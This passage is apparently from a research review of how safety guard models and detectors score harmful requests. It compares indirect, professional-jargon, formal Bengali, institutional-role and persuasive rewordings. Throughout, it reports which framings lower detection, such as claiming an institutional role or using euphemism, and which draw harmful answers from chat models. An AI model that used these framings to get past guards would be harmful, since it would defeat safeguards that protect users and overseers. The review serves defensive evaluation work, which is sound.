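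Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, roughly reversed Karne's experiment by changing what a request asks for while keeping its topic and form similar. The main test used 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request, and probes from five models. At thresholds set on ordinary data, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. The harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so the probes carried some information about the requested action. However, scores varied so much from pair to pair that no single threshold separated harmful from harmless requests well. Even with thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23% to 33%. Changing the wording moved the score a great deal in Karne's experiment, but changing the request in Schwarz's often left the score on the same side of the threshold.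 Both results are what one would expect from probes that rely too much on topic and phrasing.

### Stacking detectors

A pair of stacked detectors flags a request if either one does. Karne's best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless chats, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 when its threshold was set to flag the same share. With both thresholds tightened so that the pair flagged only 1% of harmless chats, it let through 163. All seven detectors together let through 184 at the same 1% rate. Averaging two detectors' scores beat the best single detector for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133.

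The paper's figures suggest that the limit on false alarms hampers combined detectors more than the shared blind spot that Karne blames. Each extra detector adds its own false alarms, so every detector in the combination has to run at a stricter threshold. Even if the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been unrelated, the pair would have missed 149 requests at the 1% limit, hardly fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The overlap in their misses adds only about 14 more. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on all three wordings helped far more than any combination of detectors.

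### Steering a guard from indirect to blunt

The rewriting experiment shows that changing the wording changes the verdict, but not which property of the wording is responsible, because the versions also differ in vocabulary and length (a median of 46 tokens for indirect wording, 20 for direct and 32 for blunt). Karne therefore kept the wording fixed and intervened inside Qwen3Guard.

The first step was to find a direction. For half of the requests, Karne recorded the guard's activations at eight of its layers, once for the blunt version and once for the indirect one, and subtracted the second from the first. The average of these differences at each layer is the explicitness direction. The second step used the other half of the requests, and only the indirect versions that Gemma answers. While the guard processed each request, Karne replaced the activations h of every token in it, at the same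 eight layers, with

h + α · s · e,

where e is the explicitness direction scaled to length one, s is the average size of the shift from indirect to blunt, and α sets the strength of the push. At α = 1 the activations move as far as they would on average if someone had rewritten the request bluntly. The last step was to compare the guard's verdicts at its usual threshold.

Karne ran three controls. The first removed the part of the direction that overlaps with the guard's own harm direction, which is the average difference between the guard's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The second used a direction computed from 450 harmless chats rewritten at the same three levels. The third used random directions of the same size.

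| Strength α | Explicitness direction | Harm part removed | Learned from harmless chats | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Random pushes did almost nothing, so disturbing the guard doesn't by itself explain the effect. The direction from harmless chats is the most informative, because it can't have picked up harmfulness from examples that contained none. It still raised the flag rate from 26% to 96%. It also raised the guard's internal harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, slightly more than the original direction did. So in Qwen3Guard, making harmless text blunter moves the activations toward those of harmful text.

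This is good evidence that features tied to explicitness can determine the guard's verdict while the text stays fixed, but weaker evidence that they explain why the guard missed these requests. The explicitness direction averages over all the differences between the two versions, including length and the presence of harm words. Karne also reports steering only for harmful requests, and the results would look the same if steering made the guard flag everything. Steering on harmless indirect requests would show whether the guard could still tell them from harmful ones. The experiment covers one guard, and removing a single harm direction may leave other information about harm in place. Karne calls the result consistent with the explicitness account but does not call it proof.

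### Is the detector reading the request or the refusal?

Mishra and colleagues offer a partly different explanation for detectors that read activations. They tested 38 such detectors, built from the activations of 15 open models, on 2,248 reworded prompts, 1,712 of them harmful. Some had surface changes such as slang, misspellings or technical terms, others included an argument that made the request sound legitimate, and the rest used disguises like those in attacks on chatbots.

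Their main test takes two models, A and B, and looks only at the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. A detector that judges the text alone has no way of knowing which model it is attached to. A detector that picks up A's plan to refuse will give higher scores to the prompts A refuses. The team computed

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1,

where π(A) is the AUROC with which A's detector predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π(B) is the same for B. Π is 0 for any score that doesn't depend on the model. It was about 0.49 on the reworded prompts for the probability that the model's reply opens with a refusal, which served as the reference for a detector that reads the decision itself.

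Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 when it read the activations at the end of the request, and 0.42 when it read them just before the reply. At the end of the request, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the 32% that the models refused at the same false alarm rate. It beat refusal only when it read the activations just before the reply. Among the other detectors, a higher Π also went with a larger gain over refusal. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain of at most 3 points, and those at 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points.

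The one exception came when the team set thresholds using only harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Some largely independent probes then beat refusal by about 50 points, but they also flagged at least 59% of the disguised harmless prompts, compared with 4% for refusal.

Mishra and colleagues accept Karne's explanation for detectors that read the end of the request. They argue that a detector that reads the position just before the reply misses harmful requests the model answers because it is picking up the model's decision to answer. Karne's linear probe and Latent Guard both read the end of the request, so explicitness remains a good candidate explanation for their misses. The attention probe also reads the tokens after the request, so it may be picking up some of the decision.

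The two studies counted answers differently. Karne used a model to judge each reply and had people check a sample. Mishra and colleagues used phrase-matching, and only 13 of the 135 audited replies it had counted as answers gave harmful help. Their estimate that Llama Guard 3 caught refused prompts 4.2 times as often as answered ones is therefore hard to compare with Karne's 6.4.

They also found that Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain wording once a legitimising argument surrounded them. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.03, however, so it still ranked these requests well above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught many of them. On Karne's requests, by contrast, its AUROC fell from 0.94 in direct wording to 0.70 in indirect wording. This is probably because a request surrounded by an argument can still name the harmful act, whereas indirect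 wording tends to remove the name.

The size of this blind spot varies between detectors. Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. Given a written definition of harm, it caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the same false alarm rate, including 52% of those the models had answered. But it has the same trouble with thresholds as Llama Guard 3, and it missed 46% of the requests it had caught in plain wording when they came with a legitimising argument.

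### From explicitness to register

Neither study compares a plain request with the same request written as a clinical note, a journal article or a legal brief. Mishra and colleagues included technical terms among their changes, but pooled them with slang and misspellings. Applying the results to these registers requires assuming that writing in them is less explicit, and often it isn't. An autopsy report names the cause of death more plainly than most relatives would, and an indictment has to set out the act and the victim. Friends can also hint at something in ordinary language. If explicitness were all that mattered, guards would flag the indictment at least as readily as an everyday account of the same crime, and the register gap for legal prose would be zero or negative.

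Limited evidence suggests that a change of register doesn't work mainly by making text less explicit. Llama Guard 3 had the largest explicitness gap of Karne's four guards, but in *Know Thy Judge* it missed only one of 50 harmful answers retold as stories. Those stories kept the harmful information, perhaps in plain view. The comparison is loose, since one study used requests and the other used answers.

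Differences in explicitness could still plausibly explain part of some gaps in detection between registers. Academic prose often leaves out who did what to whom, and clinical notes replace everyday words with technical ones. Rewriting a request in either register might also make it less direct, and guards such as Qwen3Guard would then probably miss it more often.

Karne's levels also mix explicitness with stated purpose. An indirect version could include a fictional frame or an innocent pretext, and a blunt one could declare bad intent. A guard can correctly treat declared bad intent as evidence of harm, which is one reason to prefer direct wording as the baseline. The pretexts are more of a problem, because some of the gap between direct and indirect requests may come from guards treating them as evidence that a request is harmless. Karne has released all the rewrites with the guards' scores,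 so anyone could check this by comparing the indirect requests that claim a purpose with those that don't.

Measuring a register gap would take four versions of each request: a direct and an indirect version in everyday wording, and the same two in clinical wording. None would state a purpose. The difference in detection between the two direct versions would then be the effect of register with explicitness held fixed.

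## Medical, legal and financial wording

Professional language can cause a detector trouble that everyday hints don't, because the detector may not recognize the terms. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "haircut", which in finance is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help misrepresenting an asset, but a guard that interprets the word in its everyday sense could easily let the request through. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, argues that guards trained on general conversation lack the knowledge to catch such harm. The researchers built a dataset to test this claim and trained their own guard, also called ExpGuard, on most of it.

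### From Wikipedia terms to labelled requests

The dataset contains 58,928 labelled prompts, many of them with answers. Only 22,182 concern finance, medicine or law, and the other 36,746 come from real chats and older safety collections. Choi and colleagues kept 2,275 of the professional items for testing (964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal) and used the rest for training.

The researchers first collected about 766,000 page titles from Wikipedia's medical, legal and financial categories. Automatic filters and three human annotators cut these to 2,646 technical terms that could plausibly come up in a harmful request. GPT-4o then used each term's Wikipedia summary to write harmful requests about it. It also turned Wikipedia articles into harmless, mostly educational questions. Mistral 7B, an older model that rarely refuses, wrote the answers, and Gemma 3 wrote the refusals.

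Three language models labelled every item as one of 13 kinds of harm or as "unharmful". The team kept an item only if at least two models chose the label the team had intended. All three models agreed on 76% of the financial items and 69% of the legal ones, but only 50% of the medical ones. Some disagreements are easy to understand. For example, one model classed an answer about profiting from price delays between currency markets as fraud, while the other two classed it as an ordinary trading strategy.

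Experts checked only the financial test items. Three of the paper's authors, who work in a bank, agreed almost perfectly with the models, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers. But they could see the models' label while choosing their own, and they were told to call a request unsafe only if it sought illegal behaviour. Choi and colleagues take the agreement as support for the medical and legal labels too. It is weak evidence for the medical labels, because the labelling models disagreed most on medicine and dangerous medical advice is often legal.

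### Existing guards on professional requests

These are the error rates on requests at each guard's default threshold. The general columns are averages over public benchmarks.

| Guard model | Missed, finance | Missed, medicine | Missed, law | Missed, general | False alarms, professional | False alarms, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 99.0% | 76.1% | 93.7% | 38.4% | 0.1% | 9.4% |
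| Llama Guard 3 | 39.6% | 39.9% | 46.0% | 26.8% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 28.8% | 23.7% | 28.2% | 32.0% | 25.2% | 5.9% |
| WildGuard | 24.5% | 30.0% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 17.6% |
| Aegis-Guard (Defensive) | 18.2% | 32.1% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 6.7% | 28.0% |
| ExpGuard | 9.7% | 14.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 2.4% | 14.8% |

WildGuard missed about three times as many professional requests as general ones, and ShieldGemma missed nearly all the financial and legal ones. Law had the highest miss rate of any field for Llama Guard 3 but the lowest for WildGuard and Aegis-Guard.

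WildGuard also flagged far fewer harmless professional requests than harmless general ones, so its F1 was almost the same on both (84.4 and 84.2 out of 100). With its threshold reset to give a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 67% of the harmful professional requests, more than on four of the five general benchmarks where this can be measured. ShieldGemma caught 1% of the harmful financial requests at its default threshold and 62% when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. Much of the problem for these two guards is that they give professional requests low scores, whether harmful or harmless. Llama Guard 3 still did worse on professional requests at a 1% false alarm rate, catching 36% of the harmful ones compared with an average of 48% on the general benchmarks.

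These results aren't directly comparable, though, because the harmless professional items are mostly encyclopaedia-style questions, while some of the general benchmarks include harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. This probably makes the professional test easier for a guard that scores requests by how alarming they sound.

Choi and colleagues also tested older moderation tools. OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and the open toxicity classifier Detoxify all had F1 scores below 1 out of 100, which the paper presents as a severe limitation. But these tools look for things like insults, threats and hate, while the test includes fraud and unqualified professional advice. A tool may therefore miss tax fraud because its content rules don't cover fraud, rather than because the wording misled it.

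### What domain training changed

ExpGuard beat every existing guard in the comparison in all three fields, for both requests and answers.

| F1, out of 100 | Field | WildGuard | Best existing guard | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Finance | 84.8 | 84.8 | 94.1 |
| | Medicine | 81.0 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| | Law | 88.0 | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| Answers | Finance | 82.4 | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| | Medicine | 62.8 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
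| | Law | 83.1 | 88.1 | 92.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.3 points on answers is relative to WildGuard. The gain over Aegis-Guard, the best existing guard on answers overall, is 5.5 points.

Other differences between the guards could also have contributed to these gains, so Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the professional examples. Its F1 on professional requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's score. Its F1 on answers fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, less than the variation across three training runs that differed only in their random seed (91.4 to 93.3). The professional examples therefore explain most of the gain on requests but hardly any of the gain on answers. The paper doesn't break this comparison down by field.

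On harmless professional requests, ExpGuard raised slightly fewer false alarms than WildGuard. On harmless answers it raised many more, flagging 6.8% overall and 10.5% of legal answers, while WildGuard flagged 1.1% overall. When both guards ran at a 1% false alarm rate, each caught 64.2% of the harmful answers, and WildGuard did slightly better in medicine and law. That rate allows only one or two false alarms per field, so the small differences mean little, but ExpGuard's large lead over WildGuard on answers disappears. Its lead on requests remains at the same false alarm rate, with 86% of harmful requests caught against WildGuard's 67%.

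Training on the professional examples did not appear to weaken ExpGuard on the general benchmarks, where its average F1 was 0.6 points higher with those examples than without them, for both requests and answers.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues had a stronger model write ExpGuard's training answers. ExpGuard's F1 on medical answers rose from 86.2 to 90.7, but its average on the general benchmarks fell from 78.5 to 74.3. They suggest that older and smaller models wrote many of the answers in those benchmarks, so the original training answers were closer to them in style. If so, a guard's accuracy depends partly on whether its training data included harmful text in a similar style.

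### Unfamiliar terms, hidden harm or reassuring tone

A guard might miss a harmful professional request because it doesn't recognise a term. It might also recognise every word but not the harm. For example, one harmful request in the dataset is about using jury selection to keep people with diverse viewpoints off a jury, and judging it takes some knowledge of what lawyers may properly do. Or the guard might interpret the request correctly but give it a low harm score because professional prose is usually harmless.

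ExpGuard's improvement is consistent with all of these explanations. From the new examples, it could have learned terms, which professional practices cause harm, or simply that a request with a technical tone can still be harmful. It could also have learned patterns in the writing of GPT-4o, which produced the requests in both the training and the test set. The harmful requests mostly ask how to do something and the harmless ones mostly ask for an explanation, so a guard could score well by learning that difference. A version of ExpGuard with only 1.5 billion parameters reached an F1 of 89.6 on professional requests, higher than any existing guard. It probably has less medical and legal knowledge than WildGuard, which is almost five times its size, so background knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

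At least two of three general-purpose language models had to identify the harm in every harmful item. If two models missed the harm in a request, it would have been dropped, because its label would have contradicted the team's intention. The test may therefore contain a good deal of harm that small guards fail to recognise, but little that only an expert would recognise.

The shorter requests were also less explicit, because the team told GPT-4o to prefer technical vocabulary to openly harmful words. This loss of directness alone could lower detection, as it did in Karne's tests.

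The study does not compare the same request in lay and professional wording. Three equally direct versions would help show why the guard misses professional wording: the professional original, the original with each technical term defined, and a plain-language version. If the definitions restored detection, the guard had lacked the vocabulary. If it missed even the plain version, it had failed to recognise the harm. If it caught the plain version but still missed the professional one with definitions, tone would be the most likely cause. Because the definitions would make the text longer, a fourth version with irrelevant definitions would be a sensible control. Specialists would have to check the versions against each other, and harmless requests would need to be tested in the same way.

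### Other evidence on clinical wording

No published study appears to have made this comparison on a guard model for either clinical or legal language. There is very little direct evidence for legal language. The main source is ExpGuard's set of 540 legal items. No lawyer checked their labels, and none of the items has a plain-language counterpart.

Medicine has more tests, and their results conflict. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries, with false alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3%. Larger versions of the same guards missed 40% and 76% of ExpGuard's medical requests. A medical topic alone clearly doesn't defeat these guards, and how the two teams wrote and labelled their requests probably matters a great deal.

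A medical topic can even trigger flags. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive-health information, found that Llama Guard 3 flagged chatbots' answers mostly for "specialized advice". It describes this category as too vague to be useful here, since almost any relevant answer contains medical information. In Choi and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged harmless requests most often in medicine (15.6%, compared with 4.6% in finance).

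Tests of general language models suggest that vocabulary isn't always the obstacle. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a language model extracted the method of self-harm from 1,016 hospital notes and matched a clinical psychologist's reading in 95.0% of them. The model could evidently read clinical shorthand, though the notes were all known cases, so it didn't have to find them among harmless ones. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) introduces a test of whether models know clinical jargon and relates the results to how often the terms occur in training text. Running such a test on guard models would show whether they miss more harm when they don't know the terms.

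Factual knowledge may not be enough either. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that chat models complied with requests for medical misinformation even when they had the knowledge to identify the requests as illogical. This may not apply to guard models, because they judge whether a request is harmful and don't have to be helpful to a user.

Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York asked 20 language models to spot false medical claims. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations that doctors had inserted into real hospital discharge notes, but only 8.9% of myths from Reddit. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researcher Eyal Klang concludes that how a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct. A viewpoint article, *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*,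 calls the effect "clinical language shielding".

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clinical language, however. The notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims, and advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus may be harder to reject than a well-known internet rumour. Each false recommendation also appeared in a long, otherwise genuine document. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports low acceptance for a third set of texts, short clinical scenarios that physicians had checked, which suggests that clinical wording alone isn't enough to make models credulous.

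A better-controlled part of the same study presented identical claims with different arguments. Most of the arguments made the models less likely to accept the claims or had little effect, but an appeal to a senior clinician's authority made them more likely to do so overall. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) likewise found that an assertive tone did the most to make models accept misinformation. Both results suggest that confident or authoritative framing can mislead a model, although a senior doctor's endorsement adds a new claim as well as changing the register.

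Model size may matter for guards. In the Mount Sinai study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25%. Most of the guards Choi and colleagues tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) found that a medical chat model answered more requests when they looked like legitimate professional or educational tasks. The study tested the model's refusals, not a detector.

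### Self-harm in everyday and clinical language

Self-harm would suit a paired test, because a teenager, a worried parent and a triage nurse might all describe the same event. The existing tests of detectors don't pair such descriptions. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) compares detectors on 1,800 messages that the health company Verily assembled. OpenAI's moderation service missed 30% of the self-harm messages and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Verily's own filter missed 6% and wrongly flagged 0.4%, on Verily's own data. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) defines a gap in recall between explicit and implicit statements of suicidal thoughts, not between lay and clinical ones.

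In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing the register. Their benchmark has 10,003 messages about suicide, self-harm and distress, many in Singaporean idiom. They kept forum posts in their original wording and had language models rewrite other messages as the opening of a chat with a counselling bot, a search query, or an answer on a triage form. The triage answers are structured and focus on symptoms, which is quite close to a clinical register. But each source message appears in only one format, and the benchmark tests how chat systems respond, not whether a detector flags the message.

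Their quality checks show how hard a paired test would be. The rewriting models had all passed an automatic check that allowed at most 5% of rewrites to change the severity of the message. When two of the researchers reviewed samples by hand, they judged that 10.1% had failed. Some failures turn vague distress into a crisis and others play a crisis down, but they wouldn't necessarily cancel out. A gap of five or ten points between registers could be an artefact of rewriting unless someone had checked every pair.

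The labels are uncertain too. Many of the self-harm items that *GLiGuard* missed on one benchmark were personal accounts of injuries or past self-harm, and its developers argue that "safe" is a defensible label for such accounts. Some training labels are also lenient toward medical language. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades harm by level, and its lowest level for self-harm covers medical terms and content that could lead to self-harm but are generally benign. That is reasonable for a leaflet on overdoses, but a guard trained on such labels could learn to treat medical terms themselves as a sign of low risk.

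## Scholarly and formal wording

Formal prose doesn't have to contain specialist terms, so it can show whether register matters even when a detector knows all the words. Bengali suits such a test because it is diglossic, meaning that speakers use clearly distinct varieties for formal and everyday purposes. A newspaper report and a text message about the same event differ in vocabulary, verb forms and ways of addressing the reader. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) used these varieties to build a benchmark called BanglaSafe. They measured how often 18 chat models answered harmful requests in each variety and ran two guard models on the requests and answers.

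### Five versions of a request

BanglaSafe has 879 requests about 17 kinds of harm, such as dowry violence, certificate forgery and fraud on mobile payment services. A native speaker wrote 309 of them, drawing on news coverage and case files from Bangladesh. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the other 570, and native speakers reviewed each one.

Two of the five versions are in English. One is a direct question, and in the other the user claims an institutional role, such as a university researcher studying the harm. The formal Bengali version copies the prose of national newspapers and presents the request as part of an investigative report. The colloquial version mixes Bengali with English, as young Bangladeshis do online, and asks a friend for help or describes an emergency. In the institutional Bengali version, the user names an official organisation, cites laws and writes as if for a case file.

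Two annotators checked 143 of the generated requests. They agreed on the register for 93.7% of them and on whether the request was harmful for 95.1%. They agreed on whether a native speaker would plausibly write the request that way for only 51.7%, mainly because they disagreed about English words in Bengali text. The registers are therefore easy to tell apart, but it is less certain that all the requests resemble real messages.

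The formal and colloquial versions differ in apparent purpose as well as register. A newspaper investigation is a respectable reason to ask about a crime, and one model's reply to a formal request mentions the user's stated goal of raising awareness. Any difference in how models respond to the two versions may therefore come partly from the purpose.

### How the models answered

Claude Opus 4.7 also graded the 15,822 answers. A partly harmful answer names tactics or sources, while a fully harmful one gives usable details such as doses, prices or scripts.

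| Version of the request | Answers at least partly harmful | Answers fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, institutional | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, formal | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, colloquial | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, institutional | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Two people labelled 300 of the answers to check the judge. The judge's kappa on whether an answer was harmful at all was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.56 with the other, compared with 0.59 between the annotators. The judge therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The annotators' kappa fell to 0.29 when they also graded the degree of harm, so the right-hand column is less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded every answer and rated 50.0% of them harmful, close to Claude's 53.6%.

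Islam and colleagues compared formal and colloquial Bengali versions of the same request and found that the formal versions drew harmful answers 17.0 points more often. Formal Bengali drew more harmful answers in 17 of the 18 models. About two thirds of the overall difference came from partly harmful answers. One of the researchers read 200 harmful answers to formal requests and found that 194 were written as newspaper articles. The models seem to have treated the request as a writing assignment, and an article about a crime normally explains how the crime was carried out.

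Institutional framing had a smaller average effect, raising the share of harmful answers in English by 2.9 percentage points. The share rose in twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini (from 58% to 97%), and fell in six, including Gemma 3 12B (from 89% to 44%). In Bengali, institutional requests drew harmful answers 6.8 points less often than formal ones and 9.8 points more often than colloquial ones.

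The paper also reports a "language effect" of 13.0 points between direct English and formal Bengali, but that comparison changes the register as well as the language. These models gave fewer harmful answers to colloquial Bengali than to direct English, so switching to Bengali doesn't by itself make them more compliant.

### What the guards flagged

The guards were Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard. These are the shares they flagged when given only the request and when grading the models' answers.

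| Version of the request | Requests flagged, Llama Guard 4 | Requests flagged, gpt-oss-safeguard | Answers flagged, Llama Guard 4 | Answers flagged, gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 92.5% | 99.4% | 18.9% | 54.0% |
| English, institutional | 51.5% | 90.2% | 3.3% | 59.9% |
| Bengali, formal | 96.6% | 90.1% | 22.4% | 74.4% |
| Bengali, colloquial | 88.9% | 82.5% | 20.1% | 53.3% |
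| Bengali, institutional | 75.7% | 83.9% | 11.2% | 69.4% |

Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard both flagged formal Bengali requests about 8 percentage points more often than colloquial ones, so the register gap is negative when colloquial Bengali is the plain wording. Treating the versions as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 3 to 13 points for Llama Guard 4 and about 1 to 15 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

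Institutional framing had the opposite effect, making requests less likely to be flagged. Llama Guard 4 flagged 160 of the 173 direct English requests but only 85 of the 165 in which the user claimed an institutional role, a drop of 41 percentage points. In Bengali, it flagged institutional requests 21 points less often than formal ones. The same comparisons for gpt-oss-safeguard showed drops of 9 points in English and 6 in Bengali.

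Formal journalistic wording drew more harmful answers from the models, while institutional framing got more requests past the guards. In Islam and colleagues' table, formal Bengali drew the most harmful answers but was also the version that Llama Guard 4 flagged most often. This doesn't quite support their claim that the framings which work best on chat models also weaken the guards.

Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the pattern either. The team searched twelve English safety datasets, containing 80,587 prompts, for 20 terms for harms common in Bangladesh and found only one of them, once. If the guards' training data were similar, these terms would have been new to them, yet Llama Guard 4 caught nearly all the formal requests. It may have relied on other words in the requests.

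BanglaSafe contains no harmless requests, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for any of the versions. Llama Guard 4 might flag almost any formal Bengali text about crime, including a real journalist's questions. It might also give lower scores to all institutional text, harmless or not.

### Disagreement over the answers

The verdicts on answers need separate treatment because the answers changed with the wording of the request. A higher flag rate on answers to formal requests may simply mean that those answers were worse.

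Gpt-oss-safeguard's kappa with the Claude judge on whether answers were harmful was 0.667, while Llama Guard 4's was 0.014, no better than chance. Islam and colleagues attribute the difference to thresholds, since Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of the answers, about the share that the judge rated fully harmful. A stricter threshold can explain only part of the difference. At that flag rate, kappa would have been about 0.27 if Llama Guard 4 had flagged only answers that the judge rated at least partly harmful. The published rates imply that roughly 56% of the answers it flagged were harmful by the judge's standard, compared with 54% of all answers, so its flags were almost useless for predicting whether the judge would find harm.

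Guards disagree on other material too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Both are low, but far above the figure for BanglaSafe. Llama Guard's categories give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Llama Guard 4 also flagged answers less often when requests had institutional framing. Its flag rate fell from 18.9% to 3.3% in English, although the judge found slightly more fully harmful answers there. In Bengali, it flagged answers to institutional requests half as often as answers to formal ones, although nearly the same share were fully harmful. This looks like a rise in misses, but it is hard to be confident because the guard's flags barely track the judge's verdicts. In English, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged answers more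 often with institutional framing, roughly in line with the judge.

### Expert endorsement and technical terms in English

The closest evidence in English comes from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 harmful requests with 20 altered versions of each. GPT-4 rewrote the requests in six writing styles, including technical terms and role-play, and with five persuasion techniques, including expert endorsement and appeals to evidence. These last two techniques are typical of scholarly writing, but a persuasive version can use them in ordinary language. The other alterations are translations and ciphers.

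Karne ran Qwen3Guard on these versions at the 1% false alarm setting. On average it caught 8.1% of the requests that used persuasion, compared with 40% of Karne's own indirect requests. The paper doesn't report separate results for expert endorsement, for role-play, or for the group that combines technical terms with slang, misspellings, dialects, questions and translations. The published averages imply a mean recall of about 51% across the 16 SORRY-Bench sets that don't use persuasion. These sets include the technical terms, the role-play and the ciphers, so it's unclear from this figure whether technical terms alone make requests harder to catch.

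Rewriting may have removed the harm from some of these requests. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged that 134 of 150 reworded SORRY-Bench prompts kept the original's harmful intent. If the persuasive versions lost their harmful intent at a similar rate, it would be correct to pass about a tenth of them, but Qwen3Guard passed more than nine tenths.

*SafetyAnalyst* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GPT-4o and its own detector, also called SafetyAnalyst, on each kind of alteration. SafetyAnalyst held up best on all five persuasion techniques. The system lists who might suffer or benefit if a model answered the request, estimates how likely and how serious each effect would be, and combines the estimates into a score. This may help because an expert's endorsement doesn't change what would happen if someone acted on the answer. The paper plots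 the accuracies but doesn't give exact numbers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Formal wording doesn't always increase a chat model's compliance the most. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), slang had the largest effect of the 20 alterations on GPT-5.5, raising its compliance from 17% to 26%. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, and Galisai and colleagues, in their humanities benchmark, found that chat models answered more harmful requests when the style was changed, but neither team tested guard models.

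### When the harm is in the claim

A hateful or pseudo-scientific text may contain no instructions. Its harm comes from its claims, which can be worded politely in academic prose. For example, "Left-handers are all liars" is openly insulting, but "Left-handedness showed a significant negative association with honesty" contains no insult, and a reader could take it for a finding. If the sentences were about an ethnic minority, hate speech rules might cover both, but a detector that relies on abusive words would catch only the first.

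*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, uses "implicit hate speech" to mean discrimination without slurs, threats or other openly abusive language. Such speech often takes the form of stereotypes or sarcasm. Pseudo-scientific hate fits this description, but no one seems to have measured how often detectors miss it in academic prose, so the evidence is indirect.

*How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) found that Perspective API missed well-known antisemitic codes but reacted strongly to words for Jewish identity, whatever the context. The researchers warn that this penalises people who criticise antisemitism. A historian's article on antisemitism could plausibly score as more toxic than a pseudo-scientific tract that avoids the expected words, though the study examined online content and didn't test either kind of article.

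Karne's rewrites can't answer this question, because softening a claim usually changes its meaning, and Karne notes that the method doesn't apply to requests whose harm lies in the claim itself. The 647 requests still include 79 about misinformation and 130 about hate and harassment. When requests were worded indirectly, the four guards together caught refused misinformation requests 1.88 times as often as answered ones, the highest ratio of the eight categories. The ratio was 1.78 for hate and harassment and 1.18 for cybercrime. This fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that judges are more reliable on harmful code than on harmful prose.

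Neither study used journal articles, however, and a ratio of refused to answered requests isn't a miss rate. A proper test would express the same claims in both blunt and academic prose. It would also need harmless examples that are hard to classify, such as sound research on differences between groups and papers that quote a racist theory to refute it.

### Formality, purpose and softer wording

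Softer wording lowers detection even when it isn't formal. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Bassani and Sanchez wrote veiled versions of 100 very unsafe prompts by hand, using euphemism, metaphor and ambiguity, and ran 15 detectors on both versions. The median miss rate rose from 3% to 34%, and Llama Guard 3's rose from 1% to 32%. IBM's Granite Guardian models missed only 3% to 9% of the veiled prompts. The study didn't include veiled versions of its harmless prompts, so some of the increase may reflect lower scores for veiled text in general.

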